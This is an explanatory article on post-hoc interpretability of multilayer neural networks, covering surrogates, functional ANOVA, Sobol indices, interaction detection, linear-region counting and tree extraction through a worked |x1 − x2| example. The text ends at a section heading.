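# Explaining multilayer neural networks: simpler models, feature relevance, text and visualisation

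## What a multilayer network computes and what counts as explaining it

A multilayer network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a neural network with at least one hidden layer between its inputs and output, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It takes a list of numbers, such as a loan applicant's age, income and debts, and returns a number or a class. Practitioners use multilayer networks on tabular data, as fast approximations of slow physical simulations, and as parts of larger systems such as language models. With enough hidden units, a multilayer network can approximate any continuous relation between inputs and output over a bounded range.

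Training stores that relation as a long list of weights, which nobody can read as a description of what the network does. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) call this a common reason engineers are reluctant to use multilayer networks in practice. The field that tries to remedy this problem is called interpretability, which Madsen and colleagues (2024) define in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* as the ability to explain a model to people in terms they understand.

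### Layers, weights and activation functions

Each unit multiplies every value it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. For a network with one hidden layer of H units, the output is

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ), with j running from 1 to H.

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, bⱼ is that unit's bias, σ is the activation function, vⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to the output, and c is the output's bias. A common choice for σ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

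Without a nonlinear σ, the hidden layer would add nothing. If σ(z) = z, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs, where input i has coefficient Σⱼ vⱼwⱼᵢ. The same happens with any number of layers. With ReLU, each hidden unit is zero on one side of a boundary in input space and linear on the other. These boundaries divide the input space into linear regions, and inside each region the network is exactly one linear function (strictly an affine one, a weighted sum plus a constant).

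A second hidden layer gives

f(x) = c + v · σ(B σ(Ax + a) + b),

where A and B are matrices of weights and a and b are lists of biases. A unit in the first hidden layer responds to a weighted sum of the inputs, so a reader can at least see which inputs it combines and with what signs. A second-layer unit's weights apply to first-layer units, each of which is on for some inputs and off for others. Its boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a first-layer unit. The count of numbers to read grows too: a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 1,201 weights and biases, and a second hidden layer of 100 units brings the total to 11,301.

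Even in a network with a single hidden layer, the size of one weight means little on its own. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged.

### The running example

The running example is a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU hidden units:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|

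The first hidden unit, h1, has weights 1 and −1, and the second, h2, has weights −1 and 1. Both output weights are 1 and all biases are 0. So h1 gives the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, and h2 gives the amount by which x2 exceeds x1. At most one of them is positive, and their sum is the distance between the two inputs.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
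| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The outputs at the four corners, 0, 1, 1 and 0, match XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical function that is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. No sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2 can reproduce them. If f(x1, x2) were g(x1) + k(x2), then f(0,0) + f(1,1) and f(0,1) + f(1,0) would both equal g(0) + g(1) + k(0) + k(1), but in the table the first sum is 0 and the second is 2.

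The network has two linear regions, which meet along the diagonal x1 = x2. Where x1 is larger, the output is x1 − x2, and raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. Where x2 is larger, the output is x2 − x1, and the same change in x1 lowers it by 0.1. Whether raising x1 raises or lowers the output therefore depends on x2.

### Main effects and interactions

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, is the standard statistical way to separate what each input contributes alone from what the inputs contribute together. For two inputs it writes

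f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2).

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes how to calculate each term. The constant f0 is the average output. The main effect f1 is the output at a given x1, averaged over the other input, minus f0. The interaction f12 is what remains after subtracting the constant and both main effects from the output. If the inputs are independent, the variance of each term measures its size.

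Suppose that the two inputs of the running example are independent and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The average distance between them is 1/3. For a fixed x1, the average over x2 is x1² − x1 + 1/2, so

f1(x1) = x1² − x1 + 1/6,

and f2 has the same form. This is a shallow U, 1/6 at both ends and −1/12 in the middle: an extreme x1 lies, on average, further from x2. At (0.9, 0.2) the main effects come to 0.077 and 0.007. Add the constant 0.333 and 0.283 of the output of 0.7 is still missing. That is the interaction.

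These amounts change with the reference. Fumagalli and colleagues also describe a version that fixes the absent input at one chosen value, the baseline, where the first version averages over it. Here is the same point, (0.9, 0.2), under four references:

| Reference for an absent input | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all values from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.077 | 0.007 | 0.283 |
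| Average over 0 and 1 only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.7, but the interaction at the same point of the same network can be positive, negative or absent depending on the reference, so a claim about interaction is incomplete without its reference.

The second row also shows that main effects can vanish altogether. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give another example, a model containing the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The slope of x1 is 3 in half of the cases and −3 in the other half, so the main effect of x1 averages to zero. They therefore split the input space into regions where little interaction remains. Where x2 = 1, for instance, the term is 3·x1. Splitting |x1 − x2| along the diagonal also removes the interaction, because the function is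 linear inside each triangle. However, the inputs are no longer independent within a triangle, since a low x1 in the region x1 > x2 forces an even lower x2.

### What "highly nonlinear" can mean

The phrase covers several ways the output can differ from a weighted sum of the inputs. The output may curve in one input, as x1² does, so that the effect of adding one unit to x1 depends on its current value. It may bend or jump at a threshold, as when a fee applies only above a limit. The effect of one input may also depend on the value of another, which is called interaction. A separate curve for each input can fully show curvature and thresholds, but not interaction.

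An experiment on "nonlinear" networks may therefore cover only part of the difficulty. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes simulations in which the output is a sum of separate effects, one per input, plus noise. The effects are linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and the design includes thresholds but no interactions between inputs. The researchers trained networks on these data, then correlated each input's true effect with the score that each explanation method assigned to it. The paper also reports that the methods' results varied when the data contained quadratic effects, so curvature alone may be enough to make explanations differ.

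The running example has a strong interaction and one bend, along the diagonal, but no curvature. Its main effect is curved because it averages many V-shaped lines whose points lie at different values of x2.

### Post-hoc explanations, surrogates and baselines

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. The alternative is to build a transparent model, which people can follow directly. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) associates transparency with the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc methods with "what else can the model tell me?" Post-hoc methods do not reduce predictive accuracy, but Lipton objects that people may, deliberately or not, tune such explanations to be plausible when they are misleading.

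A global explanation covers the whole input range, while a local one covers a single prediction or its neighbourhood. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining local information as how each feature of a given data point affects its prediction and global information as how each feature relates to the model as a whole.

A surrogate is a simpler model that an analyst fits to the network's outputs instead of the original labels, so a good surrogate repeats the network's mistakes. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate reproduces those outputs. It is the share of cases on which the two models agree when the outputs are classes, and R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, when they are numbers.

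Fidelity depends heavily on the range of inputs. Over the whole square, the best linear surrogate for |x1 − x2| is the constant 1/3, with an R² of 0, because tilting it in any direction worsens the fit. Near (0.9, 0.2), the linear surrogate x1 − x2 is exact, with an R² of 1, as long as the neighbourhood does not cross the diagonal. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built the widely used method LIME on such local surrogates and required the simple model to be "locally faithful" to the classifier.

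A baseline is the reference input against which a method measures a relevance score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example, or an input suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. In the running example, the baselines (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both produce an output of 0, but for the same prediction, the main effect of x1 is 0.9 with the first and 0.4 with the second.

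### What the network does, how it does it, and what is true of the data

An account of what the network does relates inputs to outputs. For the running example, "the output is the distance between the inputs" is a complete one. It leaves open how the network gets there. Take a different network, with three hidden units:

g(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

For all inputs between 0 and 1, g equals |x1 − x2|, so any method that uses only outputs in that range must give both networks the same explanation. But at (−1, 0), which is outside that range, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that models with identical behaviour can compute it in radically different ways, some of them brittle. They add that scores for inputs indicate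 which inputs matter to a prediction, but not necessarily how the model uses them.

Explaining a network's internal workings requires more evidence than explaining its behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses "mechanistic" only for explanations that concern the model itself, trace causes and make claims that a test could refute. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the dichotomy between mechanism and behaviour misleading at best, because the search for a mechanism starts from a behaviour to be explained, and researchers test a proposed mechanism by disabling or altering a part and watching the output. Such a test is easy on the two small networks above. For x1 > x2, fixing h1 at zero changes the output to 0 in the first network and to x2 − x1, a negative number, in the second.

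An explanation can describe both the model and its data correctly and still mislead readers about causes. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The records did show this, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. An explanation that reported the lower risk would have been accurate, but a doctor would have been wrong to conclude from it that asthma protects people. Sarpong and Commey warn that most relevance scores measure association relative to a chosen reference, and can be interpreted causally only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

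High accuracy does not show that a network has learned the relation its makers intended, because a model can reach 100% accuracy on a dataset through associations other than the true labelling process (*AttributionLab*, 2023). A faithful explanation of such a network would fail a test that compares it with the known rule behind synthetic data.

The choice of reference also raises the question of how to treat the data. Suppose that x2 ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and that x1 equals x2 in every record. The network then outputs 0 on every record. To find the average output at x1 = 0.9, an analyst can draw x2 from its full range regardless of x1, which gives 0.41, or use only records with x1 = 0.9, which gives 0. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither choice is right in general. A different choice performed better in each of their two applications,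 credit risk and biological discovery. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that drawing freely gives the model combinations of inputs that never occur, while conditioning on the observed inputs introduces errors from the analyst's statistical estimate. The 0.41 figure is more useful to a reader who wants to know how this network would respond to a new pair of inputs.

### Four families of method

Post-hoc methods for multilayer networks fall into four families. Each can describe the running example:

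- Simplification replaces the network with a simpler model, for instance the rule "if x1 > x2, return x1 − x2; otherwise return x2 − x1".
- Feature relevance gives each input a score, for instance 0.4 for x1 and 0.3 for x2 at (0.9, 0.2), with (0.5, 0.5) as the baseline.
- Text explanation puts the account into words: "The output is high because x1 is far above x2."
- Visualisation draws the output, here two slopes with a valley along the diagonal, or the activity of the hidden units.

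The grouping grew from Lipton's 2016 list of common post-hoc approaches, which had text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues added simplification and feature relevance, making six, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for construction research, credits both works for its own list. In their section on multilayer networks, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list five (the four families above and local explanation) but discuss only simplification and feature relevance. They write that simplification becomes harder as layers are added, that few methods handle more than one hidden layer (the rule extractor DeepRED is one), and that relevance scores have grown more popular as a result. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) repeats the same five for multilayer networks,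 so it is weak independent support for the scheme. The scheme is a convenient way to sort methods, but neither survey shows that it is the only one.

When "feature correlation estimation" refers to the second family, it means estimating feature relevance. Sun and colleagues write "feature relevance estimation", though they also mention "nonlinear feature correlation" in the same passage. Relevance differs from statistical correlation because an input can affect the output without being correlated with it. If x1 and x2 are independent and evenly spread, the correlation between x1 and |x1 − x2| is zero, because the output rises with x1 on one side of the diagonal and falls on the other. Yet away from the diagonal, any small change in x1 changes the output by an equal amount.

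Local explanation is not one of the four families because it describes how much of the input range an explanation covers, and a method from any family can be local. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2020) divides post-hoc methods by this coverage, into global and local ones. The categories overlap in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' scheme, which lists LIME under both simplification and local explanation.

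## Measuring how nonlinear the trained network is

Before choosing among these methods, a practitioner needs to know how far the trained network departs from a weighted sum of its inputs, and in what way. If the network is nearly linear over the range of interest, a list of coefficients describes it well. If most of the variation in its output comes from interactions, an explanation that treats the inputs one at a time leaves out most of the behaviour. The measures range in computation from a single regression to a count that no known algorithm can complete in reasonable time for every network.

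### The linearity score

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, introduced the linearity score, which is the R² of the best linear surrogate:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g\*(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

Here f is the network and g\* is the linear function with the smallest average squared distance from f. An analyst runs the network on a sample of inputs, fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs and calculates the R². An R² of 1 means that the network is linear on that sample, and 0 means that the regression does no better than a constant. Values slightly below 0 can occur when the analyst tests the regression on data not used to fit it.

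In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (2025), Eshbaugh applied the score to one synthetic dataset, y = x·sin(x) plus noise with x between −4 and 4, and to three real ones. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a ReLU network, then fitted one linear model to the network's outputs (the surrogate) and another directly to the data. The first three columns of numbers show how well each model predicts the real target.

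| Dataset | R² of linear model | R² of network | R² of surrogate | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·sin(x) | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| California house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The paper's text reports an R² of 0.67 for the insurance surrogate on real costs, well below the linear model's 0.78. The 0.67 is almost certainly a mistake, because the results table lists 0.7835 and the average of five runs is 0.7832, while 0.6659 is the linearity score for concrete. The surrogate therefore did about as well as the linear model on insurance costs, and both did worse than the network.

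Eshbaugh concludes that a surrogate can follow a network closely and still lose what makes the network accurate. This mostly follows from arithmetic. If the network's errors are uncorrelated with its output and with each input, the best linear surrogate is also the best linear model of the data, and its R² on the real target equals the network's R² multiplied by the linearity score. That product is 0.80 for insurance (measured 0.78), 0.57 for concrete (measured 0.58) and 0.55 for house prices (measured 0.57). A linear surrogate therefore should not be expected to beat a linear model of the data, and even when the linearity score is 0.92, nearly all of the network's advantage can come from the nonlinear part of its output.

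A workshop poster for *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2026) reports a test of whether the score stays informative when the inputs shift. Eshbaugh trained the network and its surrogate on the California data without the lowest and highest tenths by income, then tested both on all three income ranges. Errors are given as root mean squared error, in hundreds of thousands of dollars.

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
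|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The score is almost the same in the middle and at the top, but the network is more accurate in the middle and the surrogate is more accurate at the top. Such reversals can happen because the score compares the two models with each other and doesn't use the true prices. One dataset with one split is not enough to show how often they happen.

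The score also doesn't show what kind of nonlinearity is present. The function x·sin(x) scores 0 because it is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line is flat, although a single curve would explain the function completely. The running example, |x1 − x2|, also scores 0, but no pair of curves, one for each input, can reproduce it.

### Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

Functional ANOVA, which splits the output into a constant, main effects and interactions, can tell these two cases apart. For any group of inputs T, *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the recursive formula

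f_T(x_T) = E[f(x) | x_T] − Σ f_T′(x_T′),

where the sum runs over all smaller groups T′ inside T, including the empty one. If the inputs are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output. Dividing each by the total gives the Sobol index of the group, S_T = Var(f_T) / Var(f).

A first-order index is for a single input, and a second-order index is for a pair. An input's total index is the sum of the indices of every group that contains it. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) estimates all three for neural networks by random sampling.

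The running example needs no sampling. With both inputs independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1:

- The average of (x1 − x2)² is 1/6 and the average output is 1/3, so the output's variance is 1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18.
- The main effect of x1 is x1² − x1 + 1/6, which has a variance of 1/180. That is 10% of the total, and x2 accounts for another 10%.
- The interaction has the remaining variance, 2/45, or 80%.

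Each input therefore has a first-order index of 0.1 and a total index of 0.9. The total indices add up to 1.8 because the interaction counts towards both inputs.

The first-order indices also divide the nonlinear share of the variance into two parts. For independent inputs, their sum is the R² of the best additive surrogate, a model with one freely shaped curve per input. The linearity score is the linear share of the variance, the sum minus that score is the share due to curves and thresholds in single inputs, and the rest is due to interactions. For |x1 − x2| the three shares are 0, 20% and 80%. For x·sin(x), which has only one input, almost all the variance falls in the second share.

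The indices can also show whether an input acts alone or through interactions, which a ranking of inputs does not. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) considers the function x1 + x3 + x2x3 − 2x2x3x4. SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, ranks x1 and x3 as equally important and the other two lower. The decomposition shows that x1 acts alone, x2 and x4 act only through interactions, and x3 does both. In a model of bicycle rentals, whether a day was a working day affected predictions only through interactions with other inputs.

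Computing time limits the full decomposition. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that the number of terms grows as 2^p for p inputs, so 10 inputs give 1,024 terms and 30 give over a billion. Estimating only the first-order and total indices takes far less computation. A common sampling scheme needs N(p + 2) runs of the network, or 120,000 for 10 inputs and N = 10,000. The usual compromise, described in *General Pitfalls*, is to keep the main effects and selected pairs, and to consider a larger group only if all the smaller groups inside it matter.

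This shortcut can fail completely, as it does for the product x1·x2·x3 when each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Averaging over any one input gives zero, so every main effect and every pair has an index of 0, and the three-way term accounts for all the variance. A search that starts from pairs would stop before finding this term. The total indices would show that the search had missed an interaction, because they all equal 1.

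*NObSP* (2026) uses the network's hidden layer instead of sampling. It keeps one input active, sets the others to zero, records the last hidden layer's activity and projects the outputs onto the space that this activity spans. Repeating the procedure with two active inputs gives both main effects plus their interaction, and subtracting the main effects leaves the interaction.

When inputs are dependent, the variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes Sobol covariances as the best existing alternative. These measure each term's covariance with the whole output, so they add up to the total, but a term can receive a negative share. The result also depends on whether the absent inputs are drawn independently of the others or conditionally on them. In the earlier case where x1 equals x2 in every record, the interaction has 80% of the variance with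 independent draws, but the output on the actual records has no variance to divide.

Dependence between inputs can also hide an interaction when only predictive accuracy is measured. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that the accuracy gained by using two groups of inputs together equals the variance of their interaction minus a term for the dependence between their main effects. If the groups contain overlapping information, these two terms can cancel, so that even a strong interaction produces no visible gain in accuracy.

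### The H-statistic

A large interaction share leaves open which inputs are responsible. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built a test for any pair of inputs from partial dependence functions. The partial dependence F_j(x_j) is the average output at a given value of x_j, with the other inputs drawn from the data, and F_jk does the same for a pair. After shifting each function to have an average of zero, the statistic is

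H²_jk = Σ [F_jk(x_j, x_k) − F_j(x_j) − F_k(x_k)]² / Σ F_jk(x_j, x_k)²,

with both sums over the records. If the two inputs do not interact, F_jk is the sum of F_j and F_k, and H² is 0. For the running example, the numerator is the interaction's variance and the denominator is the whole variance, so H² = 0.8. (Some software reports H, which would be 0.89.)

H² matches the Sobol index here only because the network has no other inputs. Two small changes to the running example separate them:

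- Adding 10·x3 leaves H² for x1 and x2 at 0.8, although their interaction now accounts for only 0.5% of the output's variance.
- Adding 10·x1 instead leaves the interaction exactly as it was, but H² drops to 0.005 because the main effect inflates the denominator.

Friedman and Popescu acknowledge the first problem and suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model when the aim is to measure influence. *REPID* (2022) criticises the statistic for its sensitivity to main effects and adds that it gives an interaction's size but not its shape.

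The test needs only the network's outputs, but each partial dependence function takes N² runs for N records. With 1,000 records and 10 inputs, testing all 45 pairs takes 55 million runs. Friedman and Popescu reduce the work by first testing whether each input interacts with any other input. This test uses a similar statistic, which compares the full model with the sum of F_j and the partial dependence on all the other inputs.

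Even when the true relation has no interactions, chance variation in the training data will produce an H² above 0. To find out how large these chance values get, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model to the data, create artificial datasets by adding its reshuffled errors to its predictions, train a full model on each dataset and recalculate H². This gives a fair reference for the observed H², but requires retraining the network many times.

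Correlated inputs cause a deeper problem. If x1 and x2 are almost equal in every record, a network can represent x1² as x1·x2 with hardly any loss of accuracy. The statistic will then correctly detect an interaction in the network, even though the two variables do not interact in the real system.

### Neural interaction detection

Running the network millions of times is unnecessary if its weights show which inputs interact. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that two inputs can interact only if both feed, directly or through earlier layers, into a common hidden unit. Anything that stays on separate paths is simply added at the output. Their method, neural interaction detection, works as follows:

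1. Train the network with a penalty on the size of its weights, which pushes unimportant ones towards zero. An optional set of small networks, one per input, runs alongside to absorb the main effects.
2. Calculate the influence z_s of each unit s in the first hidden layer by multiplying the absolute values of all the weight matrices above it. The result is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with that unit.
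3. At each unit, multiply z_s by the smaller of the two inputs' absolute weights, then add up the results over all units: ω(i, j) = Σₛ z_s · min(|w_si|, |w_sj|).
4. Rank the pairs by ω. For larger groups, take the two inputs with the largest weights at each unit, then the top three and so on, and add up the strengths in the same way.
5. Add the top-ranked groups one by one to an additive model until its accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

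Step 3 uses the minimum because it recovered the most true interactions in a comparison of six kinds of average. The choice also has a mathematical rationale. For a single ReLU unit with two inputs between −1 and 1, the x1·x2 coefficient of the best quadratic approximation is always between 0.60 and 0.75 times the smaller weight. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the score unchanged.

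Tsang and colleagues tested the method on ten formulas with ten inputs each and 30,000 data points. They measured AUC, the probability that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one, where 0.5 is chance. Neural interaction detection averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a much slower method based on regression trees, and 0.76 for the partial dependence statistic. That statistic was part of RuleFit, which builds its own model from rules, so its score does not show which detector is better for networks. On a separate problem with 1,000 inputs and 950 interacting pairs, neural interaction detection reached 0.98.

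On California house prices, the strongest interaction was between longitude and latitude, as one would expect. On one of the ten formulas, adding the small networks for main effects cut the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. That formula contains √(x8² + x9² + x10²), which three separate curves can approximate fairly well, and the small networks learned those curves instead of the interaction. The method can also wrongly report several linked pairs, such as x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3, as one three-way interaction.

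A more basic weakness is that taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights. In the running example, each hidden unit has an influence of 1 and a smaller weight of 1, so ω = 2. If the second unit's output weight is changed to −1, the network becomes ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) = x1 − x2, which is linear, with no interaction, yet ω is still 2. Tsang and colleagues give a counterexample of the same form and argue that exact cancellation is very unlikely in a trained network. Partial cancellation would still inflate the score, however. The method is therefore best for shortlisting pairs to check with the H-statistic, which uses the network's actual outputs.

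The first step also makes post-hoc use harder, because an analyst who receives a finished network cannot add the weight penalty without retraining it. Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, change the training further by penalising the number of inputs that interact, so that the network separates its interactions as it learns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, analyse trained networks but replace the strength formula with one from persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that tracks which parts of a structure remain connected as a threshold changes.

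*Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) proposes a way to separate main effects from interactions in a single prediction. The main effect of an input is the prediction minus the average prediction after shuffling that input. The interaction of a pair is the prediction minus the average after shuffling both, minus the two main effects. Oh describes these main effects as strictly isolated from interactions, but in the running example they are not. At (0.9, 0.2), the average prediction after shuffling x1 is 0.34, so the main effect of x1 is 0.36. Functional ANOVA assigns only 0.077 of that to x1 alone and the other 0.283 to the interaction. Oh's formula for the pair subtracts this interaction twice, so it returns −0.283, which has the correct magnitude but the wrong sign.

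### Counting linear regions

The number of linear regions in a ReLU network is a measure of its nonlinearity that does not depend on the input distribution. A new region can begin only where a hidden unit switches on or off.

With one hidden layer, each unit contributes one straight boundary, so n units can produce at most n + 1 regions for a single input. With more inputs, the boundaries cross and the limit rises steeply. For example, 100 units with 10 inputs can produce about 19 trillion regions.

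Depth can multiply the number of linear pieces. The function t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two peaks, because the second copy rises and falls once while the first copy's output rises and again while it falls. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two units give 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units gives at most 21.

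The number of linear regions depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Some count patterns of active units, while others count areas where the function is linear. One small network in the paper, with six hidden units, has three to seven regions depending on the definition. The running example has two regions under most definitions, but three under the broadest, which also counts the diagonal, where both units are off.

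Stargalla and colleagues then prove how hard it is to count the regions. For one hidden layer, a fast algorithm can decide whether there is more than one region, at least for the four definitions based on the function. It groups the units that share a boundary and checks whether their bends cancel. In the running example, the two bends along the diagonal reinforce each other. If the second output weight is changed to −1, they cancel, so this test can show that the function is linear, which neural interaction detection fails to do.

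Finding the exact number is much harder, even for one hidden layer. It is #P-hard under all six definitions, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers widely believe that no algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in the network's size.

With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard under the four function-based definitions. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere unless the formula has a solution, and rises above zero only near the solutions. Anyone who could quickly tell whether such a network is linear could therefore quickly tell whether any formula has a solution. With three or more hidden layers and n inputs, it is also NP-hard to guarantee an estimate of the number of regions that is within a factor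 of 2ⁿ.

Checking whether two networks compute the same function takes polynomial time for one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for two or more, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. A practitioner who replaces a deep network with a smaller surrogate will therefore usually have to measure its fidelity on a sample of inputs instead of proving that the two networks are equivalent.

These results describe the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks have fewer regions than their size allows, which might make faster algorithms possible. In practice, an analyst can run the network on the data and count the distinct patterns of active units. This takes little compute and shows how many cases share one linear formula, which matters for surrogates that describe a network region by region.

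Even an exact count of regions would be a poor measure of nonlinearity on its own, because a bend that changes the slope by a thousandth adds as many regions as one that reverses the slope. A network with thousands of regions can therefore have a linearity score of 0.99, while the running example has two regions and a score of 0.

### From readings to methods

Several popular methods depend directly on how the variance is divided. According to *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026), partial dependence plots, permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling an input) and one version of SHAP all rest on the form of functional ANOVA that draws absent inputs freely. Scores for single inputs do not show whether those inputs interact. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle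 rental model in which the effect of wind depends on the temperature. Scores for pairs of inputs, such as Shapley interaction values, can show this dependence but take more computation.

| Reading | Methods at risk |
|---|---|
| Linearity score near 0 | A single linear surrogate for the whole input range |
| High linearity score, but the network predicts the target better than the surrogate | A linear surrogate used to explain why the network is accurate |
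| Low linearity score, with first-order Sobol indices adding up to nearly 1 | Linear surrogates and single slopes; one curve per input is still adequate |
| Large interaction share, or a high H² for an influential pair | Additive surrogates, plots of one input at a time and single-input scores |
| Low first-order index but high total index for an input | Any ranking based on main effects, and any decision to drop that input |
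| Many linear regions close to the case in question | Gradients and local linear surrogates |
| Strongly dependent inputs | Variance shares, H² and any method that draws absent inputs freely |

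## Extracting rules and decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about single inputs, such as "is x1 above 0.5?", with a prediction at the end of each path. Each path is an if-then rule, for instance "if x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, then class 1". Trees and rule lists can represent interactions, which linear surrogates and single-input curves cannot, and people can follow them without mathematics. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for extracting rules, trees and other symbolic descriptions from trained models.

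Pedagogical methods send inputs to the network and use only its outputs. Decompositional methods also use the activity of its hidden units.

### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

The simplest way to query is to run a standard tree algorithm, such as C4.5 or its successor C5.0, on the network's answers:

1. Run the network on a set of records and replace each record's label with the class the network assigns.
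2. For each input and each threshold, divide the records into two groups and calculate how much purer the groups are than the whole. The usual measure is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a single class.
3. Keep the best split, then repeat step 2 inside each group until the groups are pure or too small to divide.
4. Remove branches that seem to fit only noise, and read each remaining path as a rule.

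Each split in a decision tree divides the records into smaller groups, so the choices deep in the tree depend on few records. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, solved this problem with an algorithm called TREPAN. Before choosing a split, TREPAN generates extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and uses the network to classify them. It also allows splits that test, for example, whether at least two of three conditions hold.

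C4.5, C5.0 and TREPAN are all greedy, meaning that they choose each split for its immediate benefit without considering which splits it would make possible later. This can fail on the corners of the running example, treated as a classification problem with class 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and class 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The four corners have an entropy of 1 bit. Splitting on either x1 or x2 leaves one corner of each class on each side, so the entropy is still 1 bit and the split has no immediate benefit. Yet splitting on x1 and then on x2 separates the classes perfectly.

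A tree that predicts the number |x1 − x2| across the whole square gains almost as little from a single split. The best split, with a threshold near 0.15 or 0.85, accounts for 3.1% of the output's variance, and a split at 0.5 accounts for none. But splitting both inputs at 0.5 creates four boxes that together account for half of the variance.

The Sobol indices reveal this problem in advance. At the four corners, each input has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1, so all of its influence comes from the interaction.

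### Going through the hidden units

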